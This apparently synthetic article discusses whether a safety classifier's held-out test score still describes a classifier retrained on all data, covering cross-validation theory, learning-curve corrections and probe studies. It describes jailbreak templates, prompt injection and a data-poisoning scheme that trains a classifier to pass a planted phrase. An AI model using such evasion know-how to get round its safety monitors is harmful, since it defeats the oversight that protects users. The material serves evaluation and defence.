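# Testing safety classifiers on held-out attacks and deploying a model retrained on all the data

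## The classifier that is tested and the classifier that is deployed

A safety classifier is a model that flags harmful prompts, harmful outputs or planted instructions for an AI system. It usually runs beside a much larger language model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding agent, and the system blocks or reroutes whatever the classifier flags. Developers train these classifiers on known attacks, test them on attacks kept out of training, and publish the score. Some developers then retrain the classifier on all their data, including the test attacks, and deploy the retrained model without testing it. The published score therefore comes from the earlier model. People who build and study classifiers disagree about whether that score can still be used as an estimate of the deployed model's performance.

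### What a safety classifier does

Anthropic uses classifiers to guard its model Fable 5 against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and stop the main model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. The blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another classifier, a small language model of 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes, which are tiny classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input instead of the text. The main model already computes those activations, so a probe adds almost no computation.

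Whatever its form, the classifier typically gives each input a score, and the system flags inputs that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a recall figure is nearly useless without the false-positive rate. An early version of Sangfor's classifier flagged 97.38% of attacks that used a certain kind of role-play, but it also flagged 66.87% of the harmless role-play prompts.

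False alarms matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic, which is still 500 refusals per million requests. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately set the classifiers for Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin.

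### Attack families and ordinary traffic

The attacks in a training set come in several kinds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) distinguishes plain requests for forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play or another framing to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent will read) and attempts to extract hidden system information.

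Attacks also come in groups of similar prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, notes that people share jailbreaks in online forums, that researchers have collected them into public datasets, and that many rely on a fixed prompt structure. For example, a template might order the model to play a character without rules and then ask for something forbidden. Changing only the final request produces a new prompt that is essentially the same attack. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a template, a method or a source. Two examples are near-duplicates if they differ only in small edits, such as a different request in the same template.

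Developers also produce families on purpose. Once Sangfor's staff have confirmed a new jailbreak technique, Ming and colleagues' system derives rewriting rules from 30 or more examples and applies them to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, across ten categories of harm. One round yields about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless. Kramár and colleagues similarly made one of their test sets by applying a list of known jailbreaks to every harmful prompt in another test set.

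The harmless examples teach the classifier which inputs not to flag. Fomin's collection of 18 datasets holds about 105,000 prompts, 53% of them harmless, including general-knowledge questions and office email. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary traffic from Google products, with personal details removed. They also added "hard negatives", which are innocent requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax worked.

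### From the split to deployment

The workflow at issue runs as follows.

1. The developer splits the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. The developer fits candidate models on the training set and uses the validation set to compare settings, decide when to stop training and fix the threshold.
3. The chosen model runs on the test set, and the developer records its recall and false-positive rate. This is the evaluated model, and its result is the held-out score.
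4. The developer applies the same training procedure to all the data, test set included. The product is the refit model.
5. The developer deploys the refit model and publishes the held-out score.

"Training procedure" here means everything that turns data into a model: preprocessing, the choice of settings, fitting, the stopping rule and the rule for setting the threshold. If *A* is the procedure, *D* is all the data and *T* is the test set, then the evaluated model is *A*(*D* without *T*) and the refit model is *A*(*D*).

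Steps 1 to 3 are textbook practice. The held-out score is only as reliable as the separation between the test set and everything before it. That separation fails when information about the test data reaches the model before scoring, which is called leakage. The most obvious case is copying a test example into the training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical research, also counts near-duplicates on opposite sides of the split as leakage, and advises keeping a source record and everything derived from it on the same side.

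Practice varies at step 4. Baygin and colleagues accept a final fit on the combined training and validation data, but warn that independently assessing the resulting model requires another untouched test set. The workflow above also includes the test set in the final fit. Some general-purpose software offers this as a setting. According to its documentation, Kumo's *refit_full* option, off by default, retrains the best model on the training, validation and test data to use as much data as possible, including the most recent. Sangfor instead retrains from the base model on all accumulated training data in every round but keeps its test sets separate, so each version it deploys has its own test scores.

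With a small dataset, a developer may prefer k-fold cross-validation to a single split. The developer divides the data into *K* equal parts, or folds, often five or ten, and trains *K* models, each on all the folds but one. Each model makes predictions only for the fold it wasn't trained on, so every example receives exactly one prediction, from a model that never trained on it. The cross-validation score is the average over all the examples. (Nested cross-validation, which takes more compute, also repeats the choice of settings inside each round.) At the end the developer has *K* models, none of them trained on all the data, so the normal practice is to refit the model on all the data and deploy the result.

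### Why developers retrain

Attacks are scarce and go out of date. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor had to add 15 new threats to its classifier from April to June 2026. Training on a new threat makes a large difference. Before one such round, the classifier flagged 42.58% of requests for help with gambling operations and the like. After a round with 2,740 new examples on that theme, it flagged 98.88%, and its false-positive rate on the theme fell from 17.79% to 1.5%. Sangfor had kept the test prompts out of training, so memorised examples do not explain the gain.

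Outside pressure can also force a retraining. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier to target the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it flags more harmless coding requests than before. Because that percentage covers only one known technique, it doesn't estimate recall on techniques that nobody had yet reported.

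More revisions followed within months. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, it described safeguards with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and said it was still working on the classifiers' robustness.

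Leaving known attacks out of the deployed classifier's training data to keep a test clean therefore looks reckless. If someone then got through with one of those attacks, the developer would have a hard time explaining the decision.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers, which later sections reuse. A developer has 20,000 attack prompts, 500 from each of 40 families, and 200,000 harmless prompts. The developer first sets aside a random fifth of the data as a test set. This leaves about 400 prompts from each family for training and puts about 100 in the test set. The evaluated model flags 98% of the test attacks, or 3,920 out of 4,000.

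Next the developer tries leave-one-family-out testing, a form of cross-validation in which each fold is a whole attack family. This takes 40 models, each trained on 39 families and tested on the remaining one. Average recall is now 80%, so 4,000 of the 20,000 attacks get past a classifier trained without their family. Fomin found a similar gap in practice, with accuracy between 1 and 25 points lower when a whole dataset was left out of training. Finally the developer trains a model on all the data and deploys it.

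| Model | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model, random split | 16,000 from all 40 families | the other 4,000 | 98% |
| 40 evaluated models, leave-one-family-out | 19,500 from 39 families | 500 from the missing family | 80% on average |
| Refit model | all 20,000 | none left | no score |

If future attackers only put new requests into the same 40 templates, 98% is the relevant figure. If they use a template that nobody has collected, 80% is a better estimate, but even that assumes the new template is about as unfamiliar as the existing families are to one another. Baygin and colleagues make a similar point about patients. They argue that a test on new recordings from people already in the training data cannot support a claim about new people.

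The gap also shows what a developer would lose by not retraining. After the random split, the evaluated model has already trained on hundreds of examples from every family, and retraining on all the data adds a quarter more examples from the same families. But each of the 40 models from the leave-one-family-out test was trained without one of the known families, so few developers would want to deploy it.

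Running the refit model on the 4,000 old test attacks can't fill in the last row of the table, because the model was trained on all 4,000. A classifier that merely stored the text of the 20,000 attacks and flagged exact matches would have 100% recall on the old test set, with no false alarms on any harmless prompt that isn't in the store, but it would miss every attack in which someone had changed a word. A real classifier does better than that on new attacks, but we can't use the old test set to measure how much better. A very low score would reveal a botched training run, but a score of 99.9% would be compatible with 98% recall on new attacks, with 80%, or with far less.

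### An honest number and the right model

It is easy to confuse whether a published result is valid with whether it applies to the model people are using. The result is valid if no leakage inflated it and the developer did not use the test set to choose settings or the threshold.

The 80% in the example may come from a completely clean test, but it is an average over 40 models that the developer never deployed. The deployed model itself scores 99.9% on the old test attacks, which is worthless as an estimate of its recall on new ones. Whether a figure is honest also depends on how it is described. "98% on further prompts from families we already know" would be a fair description of the result from the random split, but "98% of jailbreaks" would not, because a reader will assume it includes new ones.

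Careful splitting can settle the question of honesty. It can't settle whether a clean score for *A*(*D* without *T*) carries over to *A*(*D*), and on that there are three main views:

- The held-out score still counts, because it measures the training procedure, and the same procedure with more data should do about as well or better.
- Only a test of the deployed model counts, on data that this very model never trained on, because two runs of one procedure can produce models that behave differently.
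- Only fresh attacks count, meaning attacks first written or first seen after the refit model's training, because adversaries, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* observes, typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work.

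## The view that a held-out score still counts after retraining on everything

Statisticians have long treated the models they build during testing as disposable. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) addresses medical researchers who classify tumours by the activity of thousands of genes. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one patient at a time, a researcher with *n* patients trains *n* models. According to Simon, these models serve only to estimate the error, and the model to use and publish is the one trained on all *n* patients. He expects that model to have the cross-validated error, provided that the relationship between genes and tumour class stays the same.

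Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, reasons the same way about a single split. Raschka sees no reason to withhold the test set from training once it has been used to estimate performance. If all the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, we have no grounds to expect that training on all of them will produce a worse model. As a rule of thumb, the model will improve unless it has already reached its capacity.

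On this view, the score is still informative because the evaluated safety classifier, *A*(*D* without *T*), and the refit one, *A*(*D*), come from the same training procedure *A*. If the developer drew the test set *T* at random, another draw would have put different attacks in it and produced a slightly different evaluated model with a slightly different score. The score therefore estimates how good a model the procedure tends to produce from 80% of the data. The refit model is trained on a quarter more data, so we should expect it to do about as well or a little better. Car makers rely on similar reasoning when they crash-test a few cars and sell others from the same production line.

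On this view, the 98% in the invented example is a fair estimate of the refit model's recall on further prompts from the 40 known families. Although nobody has tested the refit model itself, the developer measured the 98% on a similar model trained on part of the same data.

### The error of one model and the average over many

The argument depends on a distinction between the error of one model and the average error of the models that a procedure produces. Let *X* be the training inputs, *Y* their correct labels and *f* the model that the procedure fits to them. Let (*x*, *y*) be a new example from the same distribution, and let the loss be 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

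Err_XY = E[ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *X*, *Y* ]

Err = E[ Err_XY ]

Err_XY is the error rate of the model fitted to this particular training set. If we count only attacks, it is the share of attacks that the model misses, or one minus its recall. Err is the average of Err_XY over all training sets of the same size that the developer might have collected.

If the developer could collect a fresh set of 20,000 attacks a thousand times and train a classifier on each set, one classifier might miss 1.6% of new attacks and another 2.3%. The refit model is one of these thousand classifiers. Each classifier's miss rate is an Err_XY, and the average across all thousand is close to Err.

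Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, also distinguish between evaluating an algorithm and evaluating a fitted model. They note that people often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a researcher might test only one fitted model and claim that logistic regression works well on the problem. A researcher comparing training methods wants Err, whereas a developer who has deployed a classifier wants the Err_XY of that classifier.

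So the view holds only if the held-out score is a good estimate of Err and the refit model's own Err_XY is close to Err.

### What a held-out score tracks

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, examined both steps in a case simple enough for exact proofs. They assumed a linear relationship between *p* features and a numerical response, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. They fitted the model by ordinary least squares, which is linear regression without a penalty on large coefficients, and measured error as the squared difference between prediction and response.

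Their Theorem 1 is surprising. For a fixed set of features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY, the very thing most people think it estimates. The proof has three steps:

1. The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed responses and the fitted values. If we add any linear function of the features to all the responses, every model in the cross-validation shifts by the same function and its prediction errors stay as they were. Bates and colleagues call an estimate with this property linearly invariant.
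3. In this linear model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent of each other, which is a classical result.

They also restate the theorem for two data sets with the same features but separate noise. We have no reason to prefer the first data set's cross-validation result over the second's when estimating the error of the model fitted to the first.

Three corollaries use this result to compare the estimate's possible targets. Corollary 1 introduces Err_X, the average error over training sets that share the same features. The estimate's expected squared distance from Err_XY equals its expected squared distance from Err_X plus the average variance of Err_XY for given features, so on average the estimate is never closer to Err_XY than to Err_X. For Corollaries 2 and 3, Bates and colleagues let *n* and *p* grow together, with *n* a fixed multiple of *p*. The correlation between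 the estimate and Err_XY then goes to zero, and the estimate is more accurate for Err than for Err_XY by an amount of order 1/*n*. In a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features, the correlation was below 1%.

An appendix covers the workflow discussed here under the name "data splitting with refitting". The held-out score, or split estimate, is also linearly invariant, so all three corollaries apply to it. It estimates Err, and in the limit it is uncorrelated with the refit model's error.

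According to the appendix, the usual standard error formula gives confidence intervals for Err that are a little too narrow, even with a great deal of data. The formula uses only the scatter of losses within the test set. It leaves out the variation among models trained on the smaller set and the gap between the average error at the smaller size and at the full size. Based on their simulations, Bates and colleagues consider this "not a major worry in practice".

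Their formulas show that retraining on all the data can change the error by much less than the random variation in the held-out score. With 100 examples, 20 features and noise with a variance of 1, the average error is 1.34 for models trained on 80 examples and 1.25 for models trained on all 100. The errors of individual models trained on all 100 have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A score from the 20 held-out examples has a standard deviation of about 0.42, mostly because of which examples happen to be in the test set.

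The reassuring result from Bates and colleagues' simulations doesn't necessarily apply to safety classifiers, which often have much larger test sets. With 4,000 test attacks and a recall of 98%, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points if the attacks are independent. If retraining typically moves recall by half a percentage point in either direction, most of the uncertainty about the refit model comes from the retraining, and the published interval does not include it.

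Very small test sets have a different problem, which is that the interval too often falls entirely below the true error. In one experiment with real data, Bates and colleagues trained classifiers to tell corn from oats in radar measurements of cropland. With 50 examples, 10 of them for testing, the interval should have fallen below the true error in 5% of runs, but it did so in 31%. The true error rate was about 10.6%, so a test of 10 examples has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no errors, and the interval then ends near 6.6%. With 100 examples, the interval fell below the true error in 15% of runs. A developer who tests a classifier on ten examples of a new attack family should expect the same problem.

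### How far the proofs reach

The theorems cover ordinary least squares, which nobody uses to build a safety classifier. In simulations with logistic regression, which is closer to a real classifier, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY was still small but larger than for least squares. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, it rose as high as 15% under strong penalties, which is still weak. The paper suggests this may be because a penalised model overfits less, which lets the estimate partly follow the error of the specific model.

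Bates and colleagues also analysed the older textbook case in which the number of features stays fixed while the data grow. In that case, Err and Err_XY both approach the best achievable error so fast that the difference between them becomes negligible compared with the noise in the estimate. This is the most favourable case for this view, because with enough data every run of the procedure produces nearly the same model. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, such as Sangfor's classifier, doesn't obviously belong to either case. Experiments would be needed to tell whether retraining it produces nearly the same model each time.

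All these results also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Attacks that share a template are not independent, and attackers can change the distribution.

The lack of correlation does not refute the view, but it limits how the score can be used. A score of 98% can be an excellent estimate of the procedure's average performance, which may be all a developer needs if the models differ little. But the score doesn't show whether this particular refit model is one of the better or worse ones. For that reason, *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study of cross-validation, accepts the method as sound for estimating a classifier's general error but advises against using it for the fixed error of one trained classifier.

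Luo and Barber raise a more basic difficulty with Err itself. They consider tests that treat the training procedure as a black box, which means the analyst can run it as often as they like on any data but can't reason from its code. Ordinary cross-validation is a test of this kind. They prove that no such test can give a worthwhile guarantee about the procedure's average error at training size *n* unless the analyst has many times *n* examples. By contrast, testing one fitted model takes only a reasonable number of held-out examples.

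Suppose a procedure works well on nine training sets out of ten and fails badly on the tenth. One good test result is then weak evidence that such failures don't occur. To be 95% confident that they affect fewer than one training set in ten, a developer would need 29 good results in a row on separate training sets, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. With 20,000 attacks in each set, that would require 580,000 attacks. Retraining on overlapping parts of the same 20,000 would not provide equivalent evidence, because one peculiarity of the data could affect every run.

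Luo and Barber show that assuming the procedure is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data barely change the model, helps only when the procedure is so stable that the fitted models are essentially nonrandom. In that case Err and Err_XY nearly coincide, as defenders of the held-out score want. But the developer has to assume this stability or support it with experience. A company has decent support for it if it has retrained and retested the same classifier many times and seen its scores move by a few tenths of a point each time, but not if it has trained the classifier only twice.

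### Why the score is usually pessimistic

The evaluated model was trained on fewer examples than the refit model. If more data improve performance on average, a held-out score overstates the error of a typical refit model and understates its recall. Baygin and colleagues point out that a 50/50 split is especially pessimistic, because the tested model was trained on only half the data.

One sentence in the main text of Bates and colleagues' paper has the direction reversed, with the expected estimate "typically smaller" than Err. Their appendix on bias has it right, and so do their results:

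| Problem | Examples | Average error after training on all | Cross-validation estimate | Estimate from one 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 500 features, 4 of them relevant | 50 | 2.37 | 2.61 | 3.08 |
| The same | 100 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| Logistic regression, 20 features | 100 | 28.7% | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| Corn or oats | 50 | 10.6% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Corn or oats | 100 | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.4% |

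In the first problem, the split estimate was 30% too high with 50 examples and 6% too high with 100. Cross-validation came closer in both cases because its ten models each trained on 90% of the data. The split estimate fell below the true average only in the last row, by a tenth of a percentage point. *Estimating misclassification error* likewise reports that *k*-fold cross-validation consistently but modestly overestimates the error.

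Raschka notes that such a bias does no harm when a developer only wants to rank models. Three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65% keep their order if every estimate is ten points too low. The bias does matter when someone publishes an estimate as a measure of a model's accuracy.

A developer can estimate the bias and correct for it. Bates and colleagues expect the average error to follow

Err(*n*) = *a* + *b*/*n*

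where *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data and *b*/*n* is the part due to having only *n* examples. Two training sizes are enough to find both constants. Suppose a classifier has an error of 22% after training on 60% of the data and 20% after training on 80%. If we measure *n* as a fraction of the full data set, then

*a* + *b*/0.6 = 22 and *a* + *b*/0.8 = 20.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.417*b* = 2, so *b* = 4.8 and *a* = 14. With all the data, *n* = 1 and the predicted error is 14 + 4.8 = 18.8%.

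The shape of the curve matters little over such a short distance. If the second term shrank with the square root of *n* instead, the prediction would be 18.6%, and a straight line through the two points would give 18%. Noise is a bigger concern because, with 500 test examples, the standard error of a 20% error rate is 1.8 points, almost as large as the two-point difference on which the calculation rests. Testing both models on the same examples cancels part of the noise, because examples that are hard for one are usually hard for the other.

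For new attack families, *n* should count families. In the invented example, recall on a held-out family averaged 80% with 39 families in training. If it had averaged 78% with only 30, the same formula would predict 80.2% for a model trained on all 40. The leave-one-family-out score therefore needs almost no correction as an estimate of recall on the next unfamiliar family. Retraining on everything may greatly improve recall on the family that was held out, but by this estimate it does little for families that nobody has collected.

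The correction can fail when the error doesn't fall smoothly as the training set grows. Bates and colleagues warn that when only a few of many features matter, an algorithm may behave very differently on 90% of the data than on all of it. If the procedure learns a rare pattern only once it has enough examples, the resulting drop in error can't be predicted from results at the two smaller training sizes. The correction also applies only to the average, so an individual refit model can still be worse than the evaluated model.

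### What other splits reveal about one model

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found, in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, that cross-validation can help judge a specific model, though the results so far might suggest otherwise. They start with one model, trained and tested on a single split of the data. Its score is noisy if the test set is small, so they make many other random splits of the same data, train and test a model on each, and use those results to improve the estimate of the first model's performance.

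The method assumes that the true errors of these models vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, and that each test result varies around its model's true error. In the simpler of the two estimators, the first model's estimated error is a weighted average of its test result and the cross-validation mean. The test result has weight 1/σ², where σ is the standard error of that test, and the mean has weight 1/τ².

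Suppose a classifier missed 2.0% of its test attacks, with a standard error of 0.4 points, while models from other splits missed 2.6% on average. If τ is also 0.4 points, both figures get equal weight and the estimate is 2.3%. If the models hardly differ, with τ at 0.1 points, the estimate is almost 2.6%, because the classifier probably did better only by chance, through an easier test set.

In simulations with 150 examples, the cross-validation mean estimated the specific model's error better than the model's own test did when the test set was small. The model's own test was better when the test set was large and the training set was small. The combined estimators matched or beat the better of the two throughout. Pan and colleagues also trained random forests on 300 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme and used the other 17,079 records to establish the true error. With 80 records for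 training and 220 for testing, the model's own test was off by 2,050 on average and the cross-validation mean by 2,040, against a true squared error of 17,665. The two combined estimators did slightly better, with average errors of 1,925 and 1,940.

These findings are compatible with those of Bates and colleagues. Cross-validation can estimate the common mean well without measuring how far any one model differs from it. When those differences are small, the mean is a good estimate for every model.

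The specific model in Pan and colleagues' work is the one trained on the training part of the split. They don't refit it on all the data, so they haven't shown that their estimate holds for a refit model. Their approach suggests a rough extension, which they don't test. A developer could retrain on many splits, estimate μ and τ, correct μ for the larger training set, and treat the refit model as one more draw from that distribution. If τ were 0.3 points, a forecast of 98% would become a range of roughly 97.4% to 98.6%, plus the uncertainty in the mean. Because the training sets overlap heavily, τ may understate the variation between separate data sets. Still, a forecast that allows for retraining is better than a test-set interval that ignores it.

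### Guidance and software that follow this view

Current guidance still endorses the practice that Simon described in 2003. In their tutorial, Baygin and colleagues write that after nested cross-validation, the developer may train a deployment model on all the development data. "The final refit does not create a new performance estimate," they write, and the developer should report the result of the earlier outer tests as the deployment model's expected performance.

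The tutorial is stricter than this first rule suggests. Baygin and colleagues don't count a locked external test set as development data. A developer who has one may use it once to assess the final refit directly, after fixing the settings and the threshold. If the result leads to any change in the model, the set becomes development data and the developer needs another. They accept the earlier score as the best internal estimate, but they don't recommend using up a locked test set for a little extra training data.

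The software company Kumo goes further with its option to refit on all three splits. If a user combines it with a second option, *refit_trainval*, Kumo trains one model on the training and validation data and reports its test results, then trains another on all the data, including the test data, to make the batch predictions. The documentation is open about the score and the predictions coming from different models. This design avoids the leakage that would result from testing the second model on its own training data.

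Training on the most recent data, as Kumo intends, is sensible, but it doesn't fit perfectly with the statistical argument, which assumes that all the examples come from one distribution. If recent data are especially valuable, they probably differ from the older data. The refit model may well be better than the evaluated model because its training data reflect recent changes, but the score on last month's data is then a less certain guide to performance on next month's.

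### The conditions the argument needs

The training procedure has to be the same both times, which is hard to arrange. Many developers stop training when performance on the validation set stops improving, and that rule no longer works once the validation set is part of the training data. The developer can reuse the number of training steps from the first run, but if there is a quarter more data, the model will make only 80% as many passes over each example. Keeping the number of passes the same takes 25% more steps. Either may be fine, but neither is exactly the procedure that produced the score. A threshold chosen on validation data poses a similar problem.

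The refit model's inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test set, as Simon's proviso about genes and tumours requires. For a safety classifier, that distribution includes the mix of attack families and harmless traffic, and attackers have good reason to change their part of it. The test set should be a random portion of the data. If it is a separately collected benchmark, adding it to the training data changes the mix as well as the amount, so the refit model is not simply the same model trained on more data.

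The held-out score counts for the retrained model only if the developer makes every choice before the test. A developer who sees the score, adjusts the settings and then retrains is using a new procedure that nobody has scored. The same is true of a developer who retrains five times and picks the model that looks best in a few manual trials. Writing down the settings, the stopping rule and the threshold rule before opening the test set prevents this and takes little effort.

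Finally, the extra data must not make the model worse. Raschka's rule of thumb applies to informative data and a model with spare capacity, and even then a refit can turn out worse. Labels are an obvious thing to check. Suppose the 4,000 test attacks include a batch of harmless prompts mislabelled as attacks. The evaluated model would rightly let some of them through, which would slightly lower its measured recall. In the refit, those prompts become training examples, and the new classifier learns to block them.

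## The view that only a test of the deployed model counts

AutoGluon is a software library that trains and compares many models on a table of data. Its *TabularPredictor.refit_full* function retrains a model on the training and validation data together. According to the function's documentation, this usually makes an ordinary model slightly more accurate, but the refit model has no validation score because no validation data are left. Users with separate test data should therefore test the refit model on them. Users without any should take the original model's score as an estimate, as defenders of the held-out score would.

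The same page warns that, without a check on test data, the refit model is "untested" and "has no guarantee of being consistent with the original model". Users can easily overlook this because AutoGluon keeps the original model but, by default, makes all later predictions with the refit version of the best model. The function also accepts extra rows of training data. If a user passes it the old test set, the refit model is trained on all the data and none is left to test it.

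The stricter view is that only a test of the retrained model, on data it has never trained on, can justify a claim about that model. The score from before retraining may help a developer decide whether retraining is worthwhile, but it can't justify such a claim.

### One model rather than an average

Suppose that 19 in 20 runs of a training procedure produce a safety classifier with 98% recall, and that one in 20 produces a classifier with 60%. Average recall is then 96.1%, which none of the classifiers has. A company that deploys one classifier for three months will have either 98% or 60% recall throughout, and needs to know which. The company can't learn the refit model's Err_XY from a good estimate of Err.

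A bad fit is worse than its recall suggests because an attacker who finds a request that the classifier misses can send it again, vary it and pass it on until the company retrains. A one-in-20 chance of a bad quarter may be tolerable for a spam filter, but it may not be for a classifier that guards against help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even though the bad runs lower the average by less than two points.

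A fit this bad is easy to detect. On 100 unseen attacks, a classifier with 60% recall would flag about 60, while one with 98% recall would flag fewer than 90 less than once in 100,000 tests. A hundred attacks are enough to rule out a failure that large, though far too few to tell 98% recall from 97%. To run this test, the developer must keep those attacks out of the final training run.

### How the refit model can differ

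The most common cause is chance. Training a neural network starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if the data and code are identical.

A second cause is that retraining on all the data leaves no validation data. During training, a developer typically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and with early stopping keeps the one that does best on the validation set. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of early-stopping rules, points out that this in effect uses the validation data to choose the model. Those examples can't be used that way once they are in the training set. A developer who trained models with several random seeds and kept the best has the same problem, because no held-out examples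 remain for comparing the retrained models.

The added examples may also include labelling mistakes or prompts that someone planted on purpose, which is called data poisoning. An attacker who knows that a company trains on user feedback might submit attacks containing an odd phrase and get them labelled harmless, so that the classifier learns to let the phrase through. If the developer splits the data at random, about four-fifths of the planted prompts are already in the evaluated model's training set, and both models probably share the weakness. If all the planted prompts are in a batch reserved for testing, only the refit model is poisoned.

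The problem would hardly change the old score, because twenty planted prompts among the 40,000 harmless test prompts in the invented example could raise the measured false-positive rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. But a test of the refit model would also miss the weakness unless one of the test attacks happened to contain the phrase, so testing the deployed model does not replace checking where the data came from.

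Finally, the software may change between the two runs. A library update can alter a default setting, and a new tokeniser (the component that cuts text into pieces for a language model) changes the classifier's input. A probe also depends on the main model, because updating that model changes the activations the probe runs on.

Kramár and colleagues illustrate how much training code can matter. They ran a linear probe on 12 public datasets with code and settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Its median AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.81. Earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with logistic regression, also a linear method. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their own learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation. An unnoticed library update would normally cause a much smaller change, but it would also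 produce a different model under the same method name.

### What 100 seeds showed for Gemini

The main experiments in the same study test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe on at most about 3,200 prompts, apart from one variant with long prompts. They put no prompt in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and they removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts from the test set because the attack inside matched one in the training data.

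They also made the test sets different in kind. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. The validation traffic included no coding requests, and the test traffic was all coding requests. Only the test included very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

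For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes with different seeds, chose the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. The loss is a weighted average of the miss and false-positive rates. To measure the benefit of choosing, they compared the chosen probe with the one with the median validation loss. Choosing by validation loss lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 across designs, or 0.8 percentage points of weighted error, but the median gain was only 0.003.

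Two of the ten designs account for most of that average. Their test losses fell from 0.076 to 0.045 and from 0.076 to 0.054. For five designs the gain was between zero and 0.004, and for one the choice raised the loss from 0.084 to 0.086.

Choosing a better architecture reduced loss more than choosing a better seed. The median-seed loss was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and, for the best design, 0.025 according to the main text or 0.027 according to the detailed results. The difference is about 12 or 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed and nearly five times the average gain. Kramár and colleagues advise developers to work on architecture first but still try several seeds.

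A refit could lose the gain from choosing the best seed. Suppose a developer publishes the test loss of the best of 100 probes, then retrains once on all the data with a random seed. For most of these designs, a typical seed is almost as good as the best one, and the extra data may make up the difference. For the design whose loss went from 0.076 to 0.045, the developer would publish 0.045 but should expect a loss closer to 0.076, before any benefit from the extra data. Reusing the best seed might preserve some of the gain, since it would at least reproduce the starting weights, but the developer would need to test the retrained model to find out.

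Kramár and colleagues also calculated how much a probe's reported loss would vary if they drew another 100 seeds and chose again. The intervals are typically wider than those for the language-model classifiers in the study, whose only uncertainty comes from the limited test set. So even when they choose the best of 100 seeds, retraining typically adds more uncertainty than the limited test set does. One version of their rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.50% and another had 2.64%, but they selected the second for further experiments because the first had far larger error bars.

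Retraining on a new kind of data can greatly change a classifier's error rates. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks hidden in very long ones. A probe of the same type trained on long prompts as well missed 1.3%. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6% on ordinary short traffic and from zero to 1.2% on long traffic, and the share of known jailbreaks it missed rose from 2.4% to 3.3%. Some of these increases may be due to the seed or a new threshold. Even so, the old scores would have overstated the new probe's misses on long prompts and understated its other errors. The same would apply to a classifier refit on its test set, if that set differed from the training data as much as the long prompts differed from the short ones.

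Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They describe their research probes in detail, but they don't say how Google trained the production probes, whether it retrained them on the test sets, or how they scored. The published losses therefore can't be used as scores for the deployed probes, and the study isn't evidence that Google deployed an untested refit.

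### Whether more data can make a model worse

People who favour refitting assume that more data help, or at least do no harm. A learning curve, which plots a model's error against the number of training examples, usually slopes downwards, but it doesn't have to.

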